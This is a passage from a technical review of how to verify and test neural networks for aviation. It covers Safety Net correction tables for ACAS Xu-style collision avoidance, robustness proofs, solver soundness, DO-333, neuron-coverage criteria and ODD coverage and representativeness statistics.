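The ten properties cover only parts of what ACAS Xu should do, whereas the lookup table has an answer for every situation it lists. If the table is the specification, the networks should agree with all of it. Two groups have achieved this with a design called a Safety Net, which keeps just enough of the table to correct the network's errors.

Damour and colleagues built the first safety net in 2021. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), they divided the input space into 304,000 boxes, with edges at the values listed in the table. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give in the box was consistent with the table. They used a fast bounding tool first, then Reluplex and another solver for the boxes it could not decide. If they could not prove this for a box,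 they stored the table's entries for it. In operation, the system uses a stored entry if the current state falls in one of these boxes and otherwise runs the network.

These proofs cover every point in a continuous region, including those the table does not list. However, the region is only a small part of the problem, because Damour and colleagues fixed each aircraft's speed at a single value and considered only the case in which the time parameter is zero.

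Christensen and colleagues gave up continuous regions in order to check more situations. They worked with HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that advise on turns and on climbs or descents respectively. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train the networks on every point in the table. There is no separate test set, because there are no unseen points to generalise to, and overfitting is welcome.
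2. Run each network on every point and compare its advisory with the table's.
3. Store the right advisory for every point that the network gets wrong.
4. In operation, round the measured state to the nearest grid point and look it up among the stored corrections. If it is not there, run the network.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
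| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

With the corrections in place, agreement on the grid is 100% by construction. Even a poor network would reach 100% with a large enough correction table. HCAS needs roughly 7,500 corrections and VCAS roughly 810,000.

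Christensen and colleagues compare the combined sizes with the 4 GiB of memory that a table-based ACAS X would need. This comparison overstates the savings, because the 4 GiB is for a much larger table than the ones they compressed. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million. A plain array with one byte per point, enough to record the advisory, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. It would behave identically and need no network. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. The study is better read as a demonstration of the method, which is also how they describe it.

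The paper maps the design to eleven objectives in EASA's concept paper and concludes that the design fulfils or partly addresses them all, including LM-16, on the completeness of verification. The argument for LM-16 is unusually clear because the paper can state the exact number of grid points and show that each one was checked. For LM-04, which calls for numerical bounds on performance with unseen data, the paper replaces a statistical estimate with an error of zero at every grid point. The claim about stability is weaker. When a state lies halfway between two grid points, a small sensor error can change which one the system rounds it to, which can change the advisory. Checking each point separately does not measure how often this happens.

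Rounding also limits the main guarantee, which Christensen and colleagues state only for the grid. HCAS lists angles 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 20,000 feet, that moves the intruder's apparent position nearly 1,600 feet to one side. The original system interpolates between table entries instead of rounding, so the Safety Net can match the table perfectly and still differ from the original system between grid points.

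The real operating range is also far larger than the range the grid covers. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid over the full range would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 for HCAS. For the vertical system, they estimate 130 million, compared with about 4 million. Checking a billion points is feasible and would take less than seven hours at the 20 microseconds per point that they measured for HCAS. It would be harder to deal with the larger networks and additional corrections that a richer table probably needs.

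Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft avoid collisions. If the table gives bad advice somewhere, a perfect Safety Net reproduces it. The missing step, which Katz and colleagues mention in their discussion of related work, is to verify that an aircraft following the networks' advice avoids the other one.

### Images and proofs around chosen samples

For ACAS Xu, "close and directly ahead" can be written as ranges of numbers, but "runway in view" can't be written as ranges of pixel values. Cofer says perception is the hardest application to verify because of the size of the networks and the state of the requirements.

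For image networks, researchers usually prove local robustness instead. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every x′ in which no value differs from the corresponding value in x by more than δ. The solver then has a precise region to check, a small box around one known image. The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the solver that won the 2026 contest, did on ACAS Xu and on several benchmarks that consist mainly or entirely of robustness properties.

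| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, original properties | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
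| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In the contest's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. The difficulty of a case depends on more than the network's size. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. No solver proved any of the traffic-sign properties, although two of the three networks recognise more than 95% of the signs in their main test sets.

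Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One network in the contest, trained this way to classify small photographs, labels 83.5% of its test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66% of them when each pixel was allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range.

Even a proof for every test image would not show that the runway detector meets its main requirement. If a team proves robustness around 10,000 images, it has guarantees for 10,000 tiny boxes, and the next frame from the camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Fog changes most pixels by far more than 2/255. In one benchmark for indoor object recognition, the regions correspond to moving the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Robustness also means only that the label stays the same, so the proof can succeed on an image where the detector misses the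 runway.

Katz and colleagues also define a global version, in which the solver compares two copies of the network on any two inputs close together. This version doesn't depend on chosen samples, but it doubles the number of ReLUs and requires the solver to search the whole input space. They could prove it only for small networks.

Another option is to describe scenes with fewer numbers than an image has pixels. For one contest benchmark, researchers attached a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera to a second network that generates the camera images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent variation in the surroundings. Nine solvers settled all 60 properties, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. The proofs cover every image that the generator can produce from the stated inputs,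 but they don't cover worn paint or standing water if the generator never produces them. Only data can show whether the generated images are close enough to what the real camera captures.

### Rounding errors and faulty solvers

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right and 1 if it does the subtraction first. A network adds up thousands of products, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. When two advisories have almost equal scores, the deployed network may therefore not choose the same one as the network in the proof.

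Solvers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound with exact arithmetic, but exact arithmetic was too slow, so their program used floating-point numbers. After every 5,000 main calculation steps, it checked the accumulated error and restored its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that these checks raise confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property's limits by a small tolerance, so one solver's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to lie exactly within the limits. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the solver still received its points, but its answer did not count against a rival's proof. They concede that their reference calculation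 also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on which software runs the network.

One remedy is to prove the stronger property that the right advisory wins by more than the largest possible rounding error. A more direct remedy is exhaustive checking. The Safety Net's list of inputs is finite, so engineers can run the final program on the aircraft's own computer for every grid point, which checks the arithmetic used in flight. Christensen and colleagues ran their speed tests on a workstation, so a developer would have to repeat the check on the aircraft's computer.

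Solvers also have bugs. The contest recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 entries, including 955 from one unfinished program and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which its developers had an AI coding tool write over two months, had none and came second. Running the network easily exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof may go unnoticed. On the vision-transformer benchmark, the solver ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT had given wrong answers on two other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may all be valid, but a program that printed "proved" every time would have earned the same score, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples and no solver found any among the rest.

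Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require solvers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check. An assessor would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the solver.

### What DO-333 requires when proof replaces testing

Aviation has had rules for this kind of evidence since 2011, when RTCA and EUROCAE published DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C. A developer who uses it must justify that the method is sound and must still run some tests on the target computer. Where proof replaces testing, there may be no test runs from which to measure structural coverage. The developer has to show four other things instead:

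- The analysis covers each requirement completely, and someone has verified every assumption behind it.
- The set of requirements is complete for the intended function. It specifies the output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- The code has no unintended flows of data.
- The code contains nothing extraneous.

A proof covers only what the requirements include, so the developer has to establish separately that they are complete. The second item makes this task explicit, whereas DO-178C mostly delegates it.

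The ten ACAS Xu properties are not a complete specification. Six of them each apply to only one of the 45 networks, and large parts of the input space have no specified output. The lookup table comes much closer, since it gives an advisory for every grid point, and a rounding or interpolation rule extends it to the states in between. The runway detector's specification would also be incomplete, because it lacks a definition of "in view" that a solver can use.

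The last two items suit ordinary code, including the program that runs the network, but not the network's weights. In a typical network, almost every input influences every output, so there is little basis for calling a data flow unintended.

Cofer proposes allowing learned components even at level A, the most critical, if they have a small number of well-defined numerical inputs with known ranges. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data. Image networks would not qualify. This goes further than EASA's initial limit of level C, but it fits the evidence from ACAS Xu fairly well. The ACAS Xu networks replaced an existing table, so a nearly complete specification was available before training, an advantage that many such components will lack. For a new function with five numerical inputs, a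 solver may be able to settle every property it is given, but the developer still has to work out the right output across the whole input space.

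## Coverage measured inside the neural network

Solvers can prove little about how a network interprets photographs, so the developers of the runway detector would have to rely mainly on tests and would need a way to tell whether those tests were thorough. Structural coverage does this for ordinary code, but a single image executes all the code of a typical network. Since 2017, researchers have tried to get around this by counting neurons (the network's nodes) instead of branches. The analogy with code is close, since a ReLU neuron can be written as an if-statement, as in the slides *testing DNN*.

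### Neuron coverage on a six-neuron network

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore, a tool that generates tests. It is the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give a formula for it, which for a test set T and a threshold t amounts to

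*NC(T, t) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|*

Here N is the set of all neurons, vertical bars denote the size of a set, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, rescaled so that each layer's outputs run from 0 to 1.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, give the weights of a small network that shows how little this can require. It has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden layers of three neurons each:

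- A1 = 4a + b, A2 = −2b, A3 = −a + b
- B1 = 2·A1 − 7·A2 + A3, B2 = 3·A1 + 6·A2 − 5·A3, B3 = −A1 + 4·A2 + 9·A3

The table shows each neuron's sum for three inputs. The ReLU replaces negative sums with zero before passing them on.

| Input (a, b) | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

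With a threshold of 0, the first two inputs reach 100% coverage. But a is zero in both, so these tests don't check the weights attached to it. If training had produced −4 instead of the correct 4 in A1, both tests would give the same results, so they would still pass with 100% coverage. For the third input, the correct network has B1 = 0.8 and B2 = 1.2, but all six neurons in the faulty network output zero. They output zero whenever a is positive and b is zero, so the faulty network gives the same output for all of those inputs.

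The figure also depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the same two tests cover only five of the six neurons, because B1 never gets above 3/8 of the largest output in its layer. The effect can be much larger in real networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one test set's coverage of a 54-layer network was 99.95% at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9.

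Among later variants, k-multisection coverage splits the range of outputs that each neuron had on the training data into k sections, often 1,000, and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage measures whether tests produce outputs outside that range. Top-k coverage counts neurons that were among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

### MC/DC for networks, and surprise

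Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC because they wanted a criterion that a few inputs could not satisfy. They treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. Two tests achieve "sign-sign coverage" of a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons' sums change sign between the tests and no other neuron in the earlier layer changes sign. Zero counts as positive.

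In Sun and colleagues' example, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) cover the pair A1 and B1. A1 goes from 0.4 to −1, A2 and A3 keep their signs, and B1 goes from 0.8 to −14. This does not show that A1 can change B1's sign by itself, as it would for a condition and a decision in ordinary MC/DC. A1's change alone would bring B1 down to 0, which still counts as positive. B1 turns negative because A2, which has a weight of −7, rises from 0 to 2. Unlike a true-or-false condition, a neuron's value can change a great deal without changing sign. Sun and colleagues added three criteria to complement the first. One covers cases where the second neuron changes sign although no neuron in the layer before it does, and it requires the developer to decide how large a change in value counts.

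Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how much the network's internal response to a test input differs from its responses to the training data, without relying on an analogy with branches. Testers choose a layer and record the outputs of its neurons for each input. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions. The likelihood-based version estimates how common the test input's response is among training inputs of the class that the network predicted. The distance-based version finds the nearest training response in that class, then compares its distance from the test response with its distance from the nearest training response in another class.

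Testers turn surprise into a coverage measure by dividing the range of surprise values into sections and calculating the share of sections that the tests reach. They can also set an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic-sign recognition.

### Experiments on whether coverage tracks errors

The early evidence for these measures came from adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered, usually only slightly, to make a network fail. Adding them to a test set raised its coverage, which suggested that coverage responds to errors. But adding them also made the test set larger. Yan and colleagues started with 5,000 images of handwritten digits, which had a k-multisection coverage of 61.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 65.87%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 68.77%.

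In a short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported preliminary experiments suggesting that adversarial inputs occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while the available natural inputs are very sparse in it. They concluded that earlier studies had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs rather than because coverage was high.

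Harel-Canada and colleagues raised neuron coverage deliberately and checked what happened to the tests. They used eight networks, of which four read handwritten digits, two classify small photographs and two steer a car from camera images. They ran two standard algorithms for making adversarial inputs, adding a term that rewards spreading activity across more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets, and they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage for each of three properties:

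| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found (inputs that fool the network) | 2 | 33 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Predictions spread evenly over the classes | 3 | 21 |

The average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% when it had the most weight. Giving the algorithm any second goal would probably have caused some of that drop, so it is weaker evidence against neuron coverage than it seems. Stronger evidence comes from a test on digits, in which Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit that the network classified correctly and altered them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network classified 45% of the altered images as an 8. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons, so the algorithm could raise coverage by pushing other digits towards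 that class.

Yan and colleagues kept the size of the test sets fixed in a study that exists in two versions with rather different conclusions. The first version, *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), examined seven measures on nine combinations of network and data. When the test sets contained only natural inputs, coverage had no significant correlation with the share of errors in 74% of cases, a weak positive one in 21% and a negative one in 5%. Randomly drawn test sets have nearly the same share of errors, so there was little variation to detect, and this result is weaker evidence against the measures than it appears. Chen and colleagues also tried sign-sign coverage on one network, with adversarial inputs mixed in, and found a correlation of −0.54 between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs.

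For the revised version, Yan and colleagues mixed natural and adversarial inputs in sets of 800, with errors making up between 0% and 70% of each set. In a second experiment, they kept errors at 50% and varied the number of classes. The table gives the range of correlations across six image classifiers and four ways of making adversarial inputs.

| Measure | Correlation with share of errors | Correlation with number of classes |
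|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
| Top-k coverage | −0.50 to 0.44 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| K-multisection coverage | −0.98 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Boundary coverage | −0.34 to 0.80 | −0.94 to 0.81 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.83 to 0.25 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | −0.60 to 0.98 | −0.78 to 0.92 |

Likelihood-based surprise coverage tracked errors best, but Yan and colleagues had set the upper limit so high that it excluded no inputs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit on four networks to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, most of the correlations turned negative. The good results may therefore depend partly on inputs unrelated to the task. Nobody has published a rule for choosing the limit.

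Neuron coverage and top-k coverage reliably rose with the number of classes in the test set, which is the main positive result for structural measures. (The correlations use the median coverage at each of ten levels, so they hide the variation between individual test sets.)

Counting errors is also an imperfect way to compare test sets because many wrong answers usually have the same cause, as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out. A test set with 400 errors may therefore expose fewer faults in the network than one with 20.

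### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

It is still unclear how structural coverage relates to the goals of testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers published up to April 2025 and listed this relationship as a challenge for future work.

Neural Coverage (NLC), a measure that Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023, uses no thresholds. For each layer, it adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary and how much they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this measure can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the test suite still includes the first two tests.

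Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the figure, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, all four tests count and the figure is 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the other two are ignored and the figure is 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42% between the highest and lowest figures. NLC also has no maximum, so a team could not conclude from any value of it that they had tested enough.

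Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers have judged coverage measures. A test set of only edge cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it skips the normal cases. This objection weakens the negative results above, since a test set with 70% errors is not more complete than one with 10%, but it does not show what a team gains by covering more neurons. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the measures against many kinds of fault, including developers' mistakes in training code and settings. They say that no comprehensive collection of real faults exists yet for this purpose.

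### What an uncovered neuron points to

One likely cause of the weak results is that no one designs a neuron for a particular purpose. A programmer usually writes a branch because the program has to treat two cases differently, so when tests miss a branch, engineers can ask what it is for.

Suppose one neuron in the runway detector stays inactive in every test. Nobody designed that neuron for a purpose, so no requirement describes what should activate it. It may respond to something in the ODD that the test set lacks, to something outside the ODD, or to nothing a camera will ever record. An algorithm can often construct an image that activates it, but the image may be meaningless. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest, had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

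A neuron may be active for many different images, some of which the network gets right and some wrong, so testing one of them doesn't show how the network handles the others. Finer divisions don't solve this. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarizes earlier criticism that structural criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. Adversarial inputs can fall into the same sections as inputs that the network handles correctly. Natural errors are so rare compared with the number of sections that covering one more section will seldom reveal one.

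Even testing every combination of active and inactive ReLUs could miss errors, because the network can be right on one input and wrong on another with the same combination.

### Guiding tests and finding gaps

Defenders of these measures can reply that a measure can be useful for building a test set without certifying it. Sun and colleagues used their criteria to generate tests and found adversarial inputs, though Li, Ma and colleagues' objection applies here too: the search may have contributed more than the coverage criteria to finding them. Despite their criticism, Kim and colleagues think NLC could help guide automatic test generation, and they think Yuan and colleagues properly designed the experiment that used it this way. Harel-Canada and colleagues' results suggest that simply maximising neuron coverage is a poor way to generate tests.

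The evidence that such measures can reveal gaps comes mostly from Yan and colleagues' result about classes. If a test set has labels, a team can count the classes directly without looking at neurons, so the measures are more useful before labelling. A team with a million unlabelled frames from test flights can't pay people to label them all, so it might start with frames that activate neurons the existing tests have missed, or frames with high surprise. Guo and colleagues describe this kind of selection as one of the main uses of coverage. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that shows developers where the gaps are by displaying covered and uncovered neurons in a diagram of the network. The tool's developers believe that this helps people understand and debug a network, which is plausible but a weaker claim than that it measures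 how complete the tests are.

The most useful comparison for a completeness claim is probably between the test set and the training set. Suppose a group of neurons is active on many of the runway detector's training images but on none of its test images. If an engineer looks at those training images and they all show wet runways at night, the engineer has found a condition that the tests lack, and can check whether the ODD mentions it. But this comparison will not reveal a condition that is missing from both sets.

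## Coverage of the operating conditions

A gap in the tested conditions is easier to interpret than an inactive neuron, because people chose the conditions and know what they mean. If the runway detector's tests include no rain at night, the team knows which photographs to take next. The ODD is often little more than a list of attributes. To find such gaps systematically, the team has to turn that list into a set of situations it can count.

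### From an ODD to countable combinations

The team chooses parameters, such as visibility, rainfall and the height of the sun, and divides each one into bins. It removes combinations of bins that cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, and counts how many of the rest contain at least one test. In EASA's geometric description of the same idea, each combination is a small box, or hypercube, in the space of operating parameters, and the team checks how many data points lie in each box.

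de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, repeat two conditions that earlier researchers set for a useful coverage measure. It should give a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven fail the first condition because they have no maximum. Boxes meet both, provided that the team keeps their number manageable, and this gives it a reason to settle for less than every combination.

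Pairwise coverage requires every pair of values of every two parameters to appear together in at least one test. Take three parameters with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Light | Weather | Runway markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Fresh |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Worn |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Worn |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Fresh |

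The four combinations left out include worn markings in rain at night. Covering them reliably requires 3-way coverage. A set of tests has t-way coverage if it includes every combination of values for every set of t parameters, and such a set is called a covering array.

### The evidence for stopping at a few parameters

Records of real failures support using small values of t. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most software failures. Progressively fewer failures involved three or more, and nearly all involved six or fewer. If no failure of a program involves more than t parameters, testing all t-way combinations is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST calls 4-way to 6-way testing "effectively exhaustive" but concedes that it can't guarantee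 finding every defect.

Testing only pairs of conditions can miss faults. One fault in the medical-device records appeared only when four conditions held at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) also cite a study of spacecraft planning software in which testing all pairs found over 80% of the bugs in two classes of planning flaw, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

All these data concern conventional software. Kuhn lists their sources as medical devices, a browser, a server, a NASA database and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The errors in TCAS were planted. When a programmer writes a faulty condition, it usually involves only a few variables, and the software fails every time those variables take the values that trigger the fault. In NIST's example, the fault occurs when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, so a single test with such values exposes it.

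A network that processes images takes thousands of pixel values as input, rather than conditions such as rain, so its errors need not depend on only two or six of the conditions in the ODD. It may also fail on only some of the images within a combination of conditions. If the runway detector misses one in twenty runways in rain at night, a single test of that combination passes 95% of the time.

NIST also recommends combinatorial coverage for machine learning, as a measure of which combinations a data set contains. This use doesn't depend on the failure data, which are needed only to infer that nearly all faults have been found once all combinations are covered.

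### Pairs and full combinations in VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS is an open-source system that gives climb and descent advice, and the Safety Net study used it as VCAS. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) used it in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* to try out a method for showing that tests cover an ODD completely. They divided its five variables as follows, and later reduced two of them to a single bin.

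| Variable | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the intruder | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine values | 9 | 1 |

The original bins make 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 full combinations. To count the pairs, multiply the bins of each two variables and add up the ten products:

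*3,200 + 3,200 + 6,000 + 900 + 1,024 + 1,920 + 288 + 1,920 + 288 + 540 = 19,280*

A suite with a separate test for every pair would therefore have 19,280 tests and reach at most 0.035% of the full combinations. A well-designed suite could be smaller still. It needs at least 6,000 tests, because altitude and time form 6,000 pairs and each test contains only one of them. The same reasoning gives a minimum for larger values of t:

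| Coverage | Combinations to cover | Minimum number of tests | Share of the full space in that minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 19,280 | 6,000 | 0.011% |
| 3-way | 703,216 | 192,000 | 0.35% |
| 4-way | 11,074,560 | 6,144,000 | 11% |
| 5-way (everything) | 55,296,000 | 55,296,000 | 100% |

Covering every pair is what EASA's LM-16 asks for. Stefani and colleagues set a stricter target, which is to put at least one test in every full combination that remains after they have reduced the space. Their method has five steps:

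1. **Grouping.** Combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no differences relevant to safety.
2. **Dependency analysis.** Find out which parameters constrain each other, and whether the relationship follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. **Constraints.** Remove combinations that are impossible or not critical. Removing merely unlikely ones requires the authority's consent.
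4. **Binning.** Use narrower bins where small differences matter more for safety.
5. **Coverage testing.** List the combinations without a test, turn them into new scenarios, run those, and repeat until none are left.

The case study did not test all of this. VerticalCAS has too few variables to need grouping, and Stefani and colleagues gave each variable bins of equal width instead of varying the width with criticality.

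They did apply two constraints. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to come into conflict in the time left. If the intruder flies level and the aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, the largest relevant altitude difference after τ seconds is

*h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet*

where 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision. With ten seconds left, the team can ignore an intruder more than about 633 feet above or below. The other constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

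Together, the constraints reduced 192,000 combinations to 76,416, a cut of about 60%. The existing simulation data, with 1.97 million rows, covered 2,001 of the remaining combinations (2.62%). Before the constraints were applied, the data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 (3.36%), so the constraints removed most of the combinations it had covered. The low coverage is unsurprising because nobody designed these simulations for coverage. The useful result is the list of 74,415 combinations that still need a test.

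Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. This is hard to accept for the constraint on aircraft moving apart, which alone removes half of the combinations, by symmetry. Suppose the aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and descending, with 30 seconds to go. The encounter is safe unless the network wrongly advises a climb, and the remaining combinations could be fully covered without anyone checking for that error.

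The larger cut came earlier, when reducing two variables to one bin each shrank the space by 99.7%, from 55,296,000 combinations to 192,000. With a single bin for the intruder's vertical rate, no test needs an intruder that climbs or descends. Stefani and colleagues justify this by noting that the intruder always flies level in their data, but real intruders can also climb or descend. They also reduced the previous advisory to one bin because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. Yet VerticalCAS has a separate network for each of the nine previous advisories, so tests of one network could fill the whole table. In the related ACAS Xu networks, solvers exposed a bias toward repeating the previous advisory.

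### Whether the data have the right proportions

A full table can still contain the wrong mix of data. EASA therefore asks for representativeness as well as completeness, and says statistical tests may suit simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes a trial of such checks, in a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace, on a network that estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining life.

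According to Stefani and colleagues, ForMuLA checked completeness by dividing the ODD into subspaces and verifying that each contained enough examples. The project demonstrated this for combinations of mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye. To check representativeness, it compared the duration of each flight phase in the data with the bell curves that the ODD prescribed. It found that a statistical test could reject data that visually matched the curve, and that changing the significance level could reverse the test's result.

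The main test in ForMuLA was the chi-squared test, which compares the observed count in each bin with the expected count:

*χ² = sum over bins of (observed − expected)² / expected*

If the data follow the target distribution, a large χ² is improbable, so the test rejects the data when χ² exceeds a limit. But χ² also grows with the size of the data set. Suppose half of the runway images should be from daytime and 50.1% are. With 10,000 images, χ² is 0.04, far below the usual limit of 3.84. With two million images in the same proportions, χ² is 8, and the test rejects the data because of a difference that is real but too small to matter to an engineer.

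Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, ran into this problem with 1.97 million rows of simulation data for each of two systems, VCAS and its horizontal counterpart HCAS. The test rejected even the time to closest approach in VCAS, whose distribution almost exactly matched the expected one. (The test also assumes independent observations, and rows recorded moments apart in the same encounter are not independent.) They replaced the test with two measures of the size of the mismatch.

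*Cramér's V* removes the effect of sample size by dividing by the number of observations: *V = √(χ²/n)*. In the daylight example it is 0.002 for both data sets.

*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares the target probability P of each bin with the observed share Q:

*D = sum over bins of P × log(P/Q)*

D is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when bins that should contain data have little. An empty bin would make D infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each one a share of one in a million. The size of this share affects D. With natural logarithms, an empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds about 0.09, but it would add 0.16 if the share were one in a billion.

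They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good and below 0.30 as moderate, and they fail a divergence of 0.50 or more. The corresponding limits for V are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. They describe these thresholds as heuristic guidance, since EASA prescribes none. A parameter passes only if every bin contains data and both measures are acceptable.

| Parameter | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
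|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS: relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| VCAS: own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| VCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
| HCAS: range to intruder | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| HCAS: bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| HCAS: relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
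| HCAS: intruder speed | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| HCAS: time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

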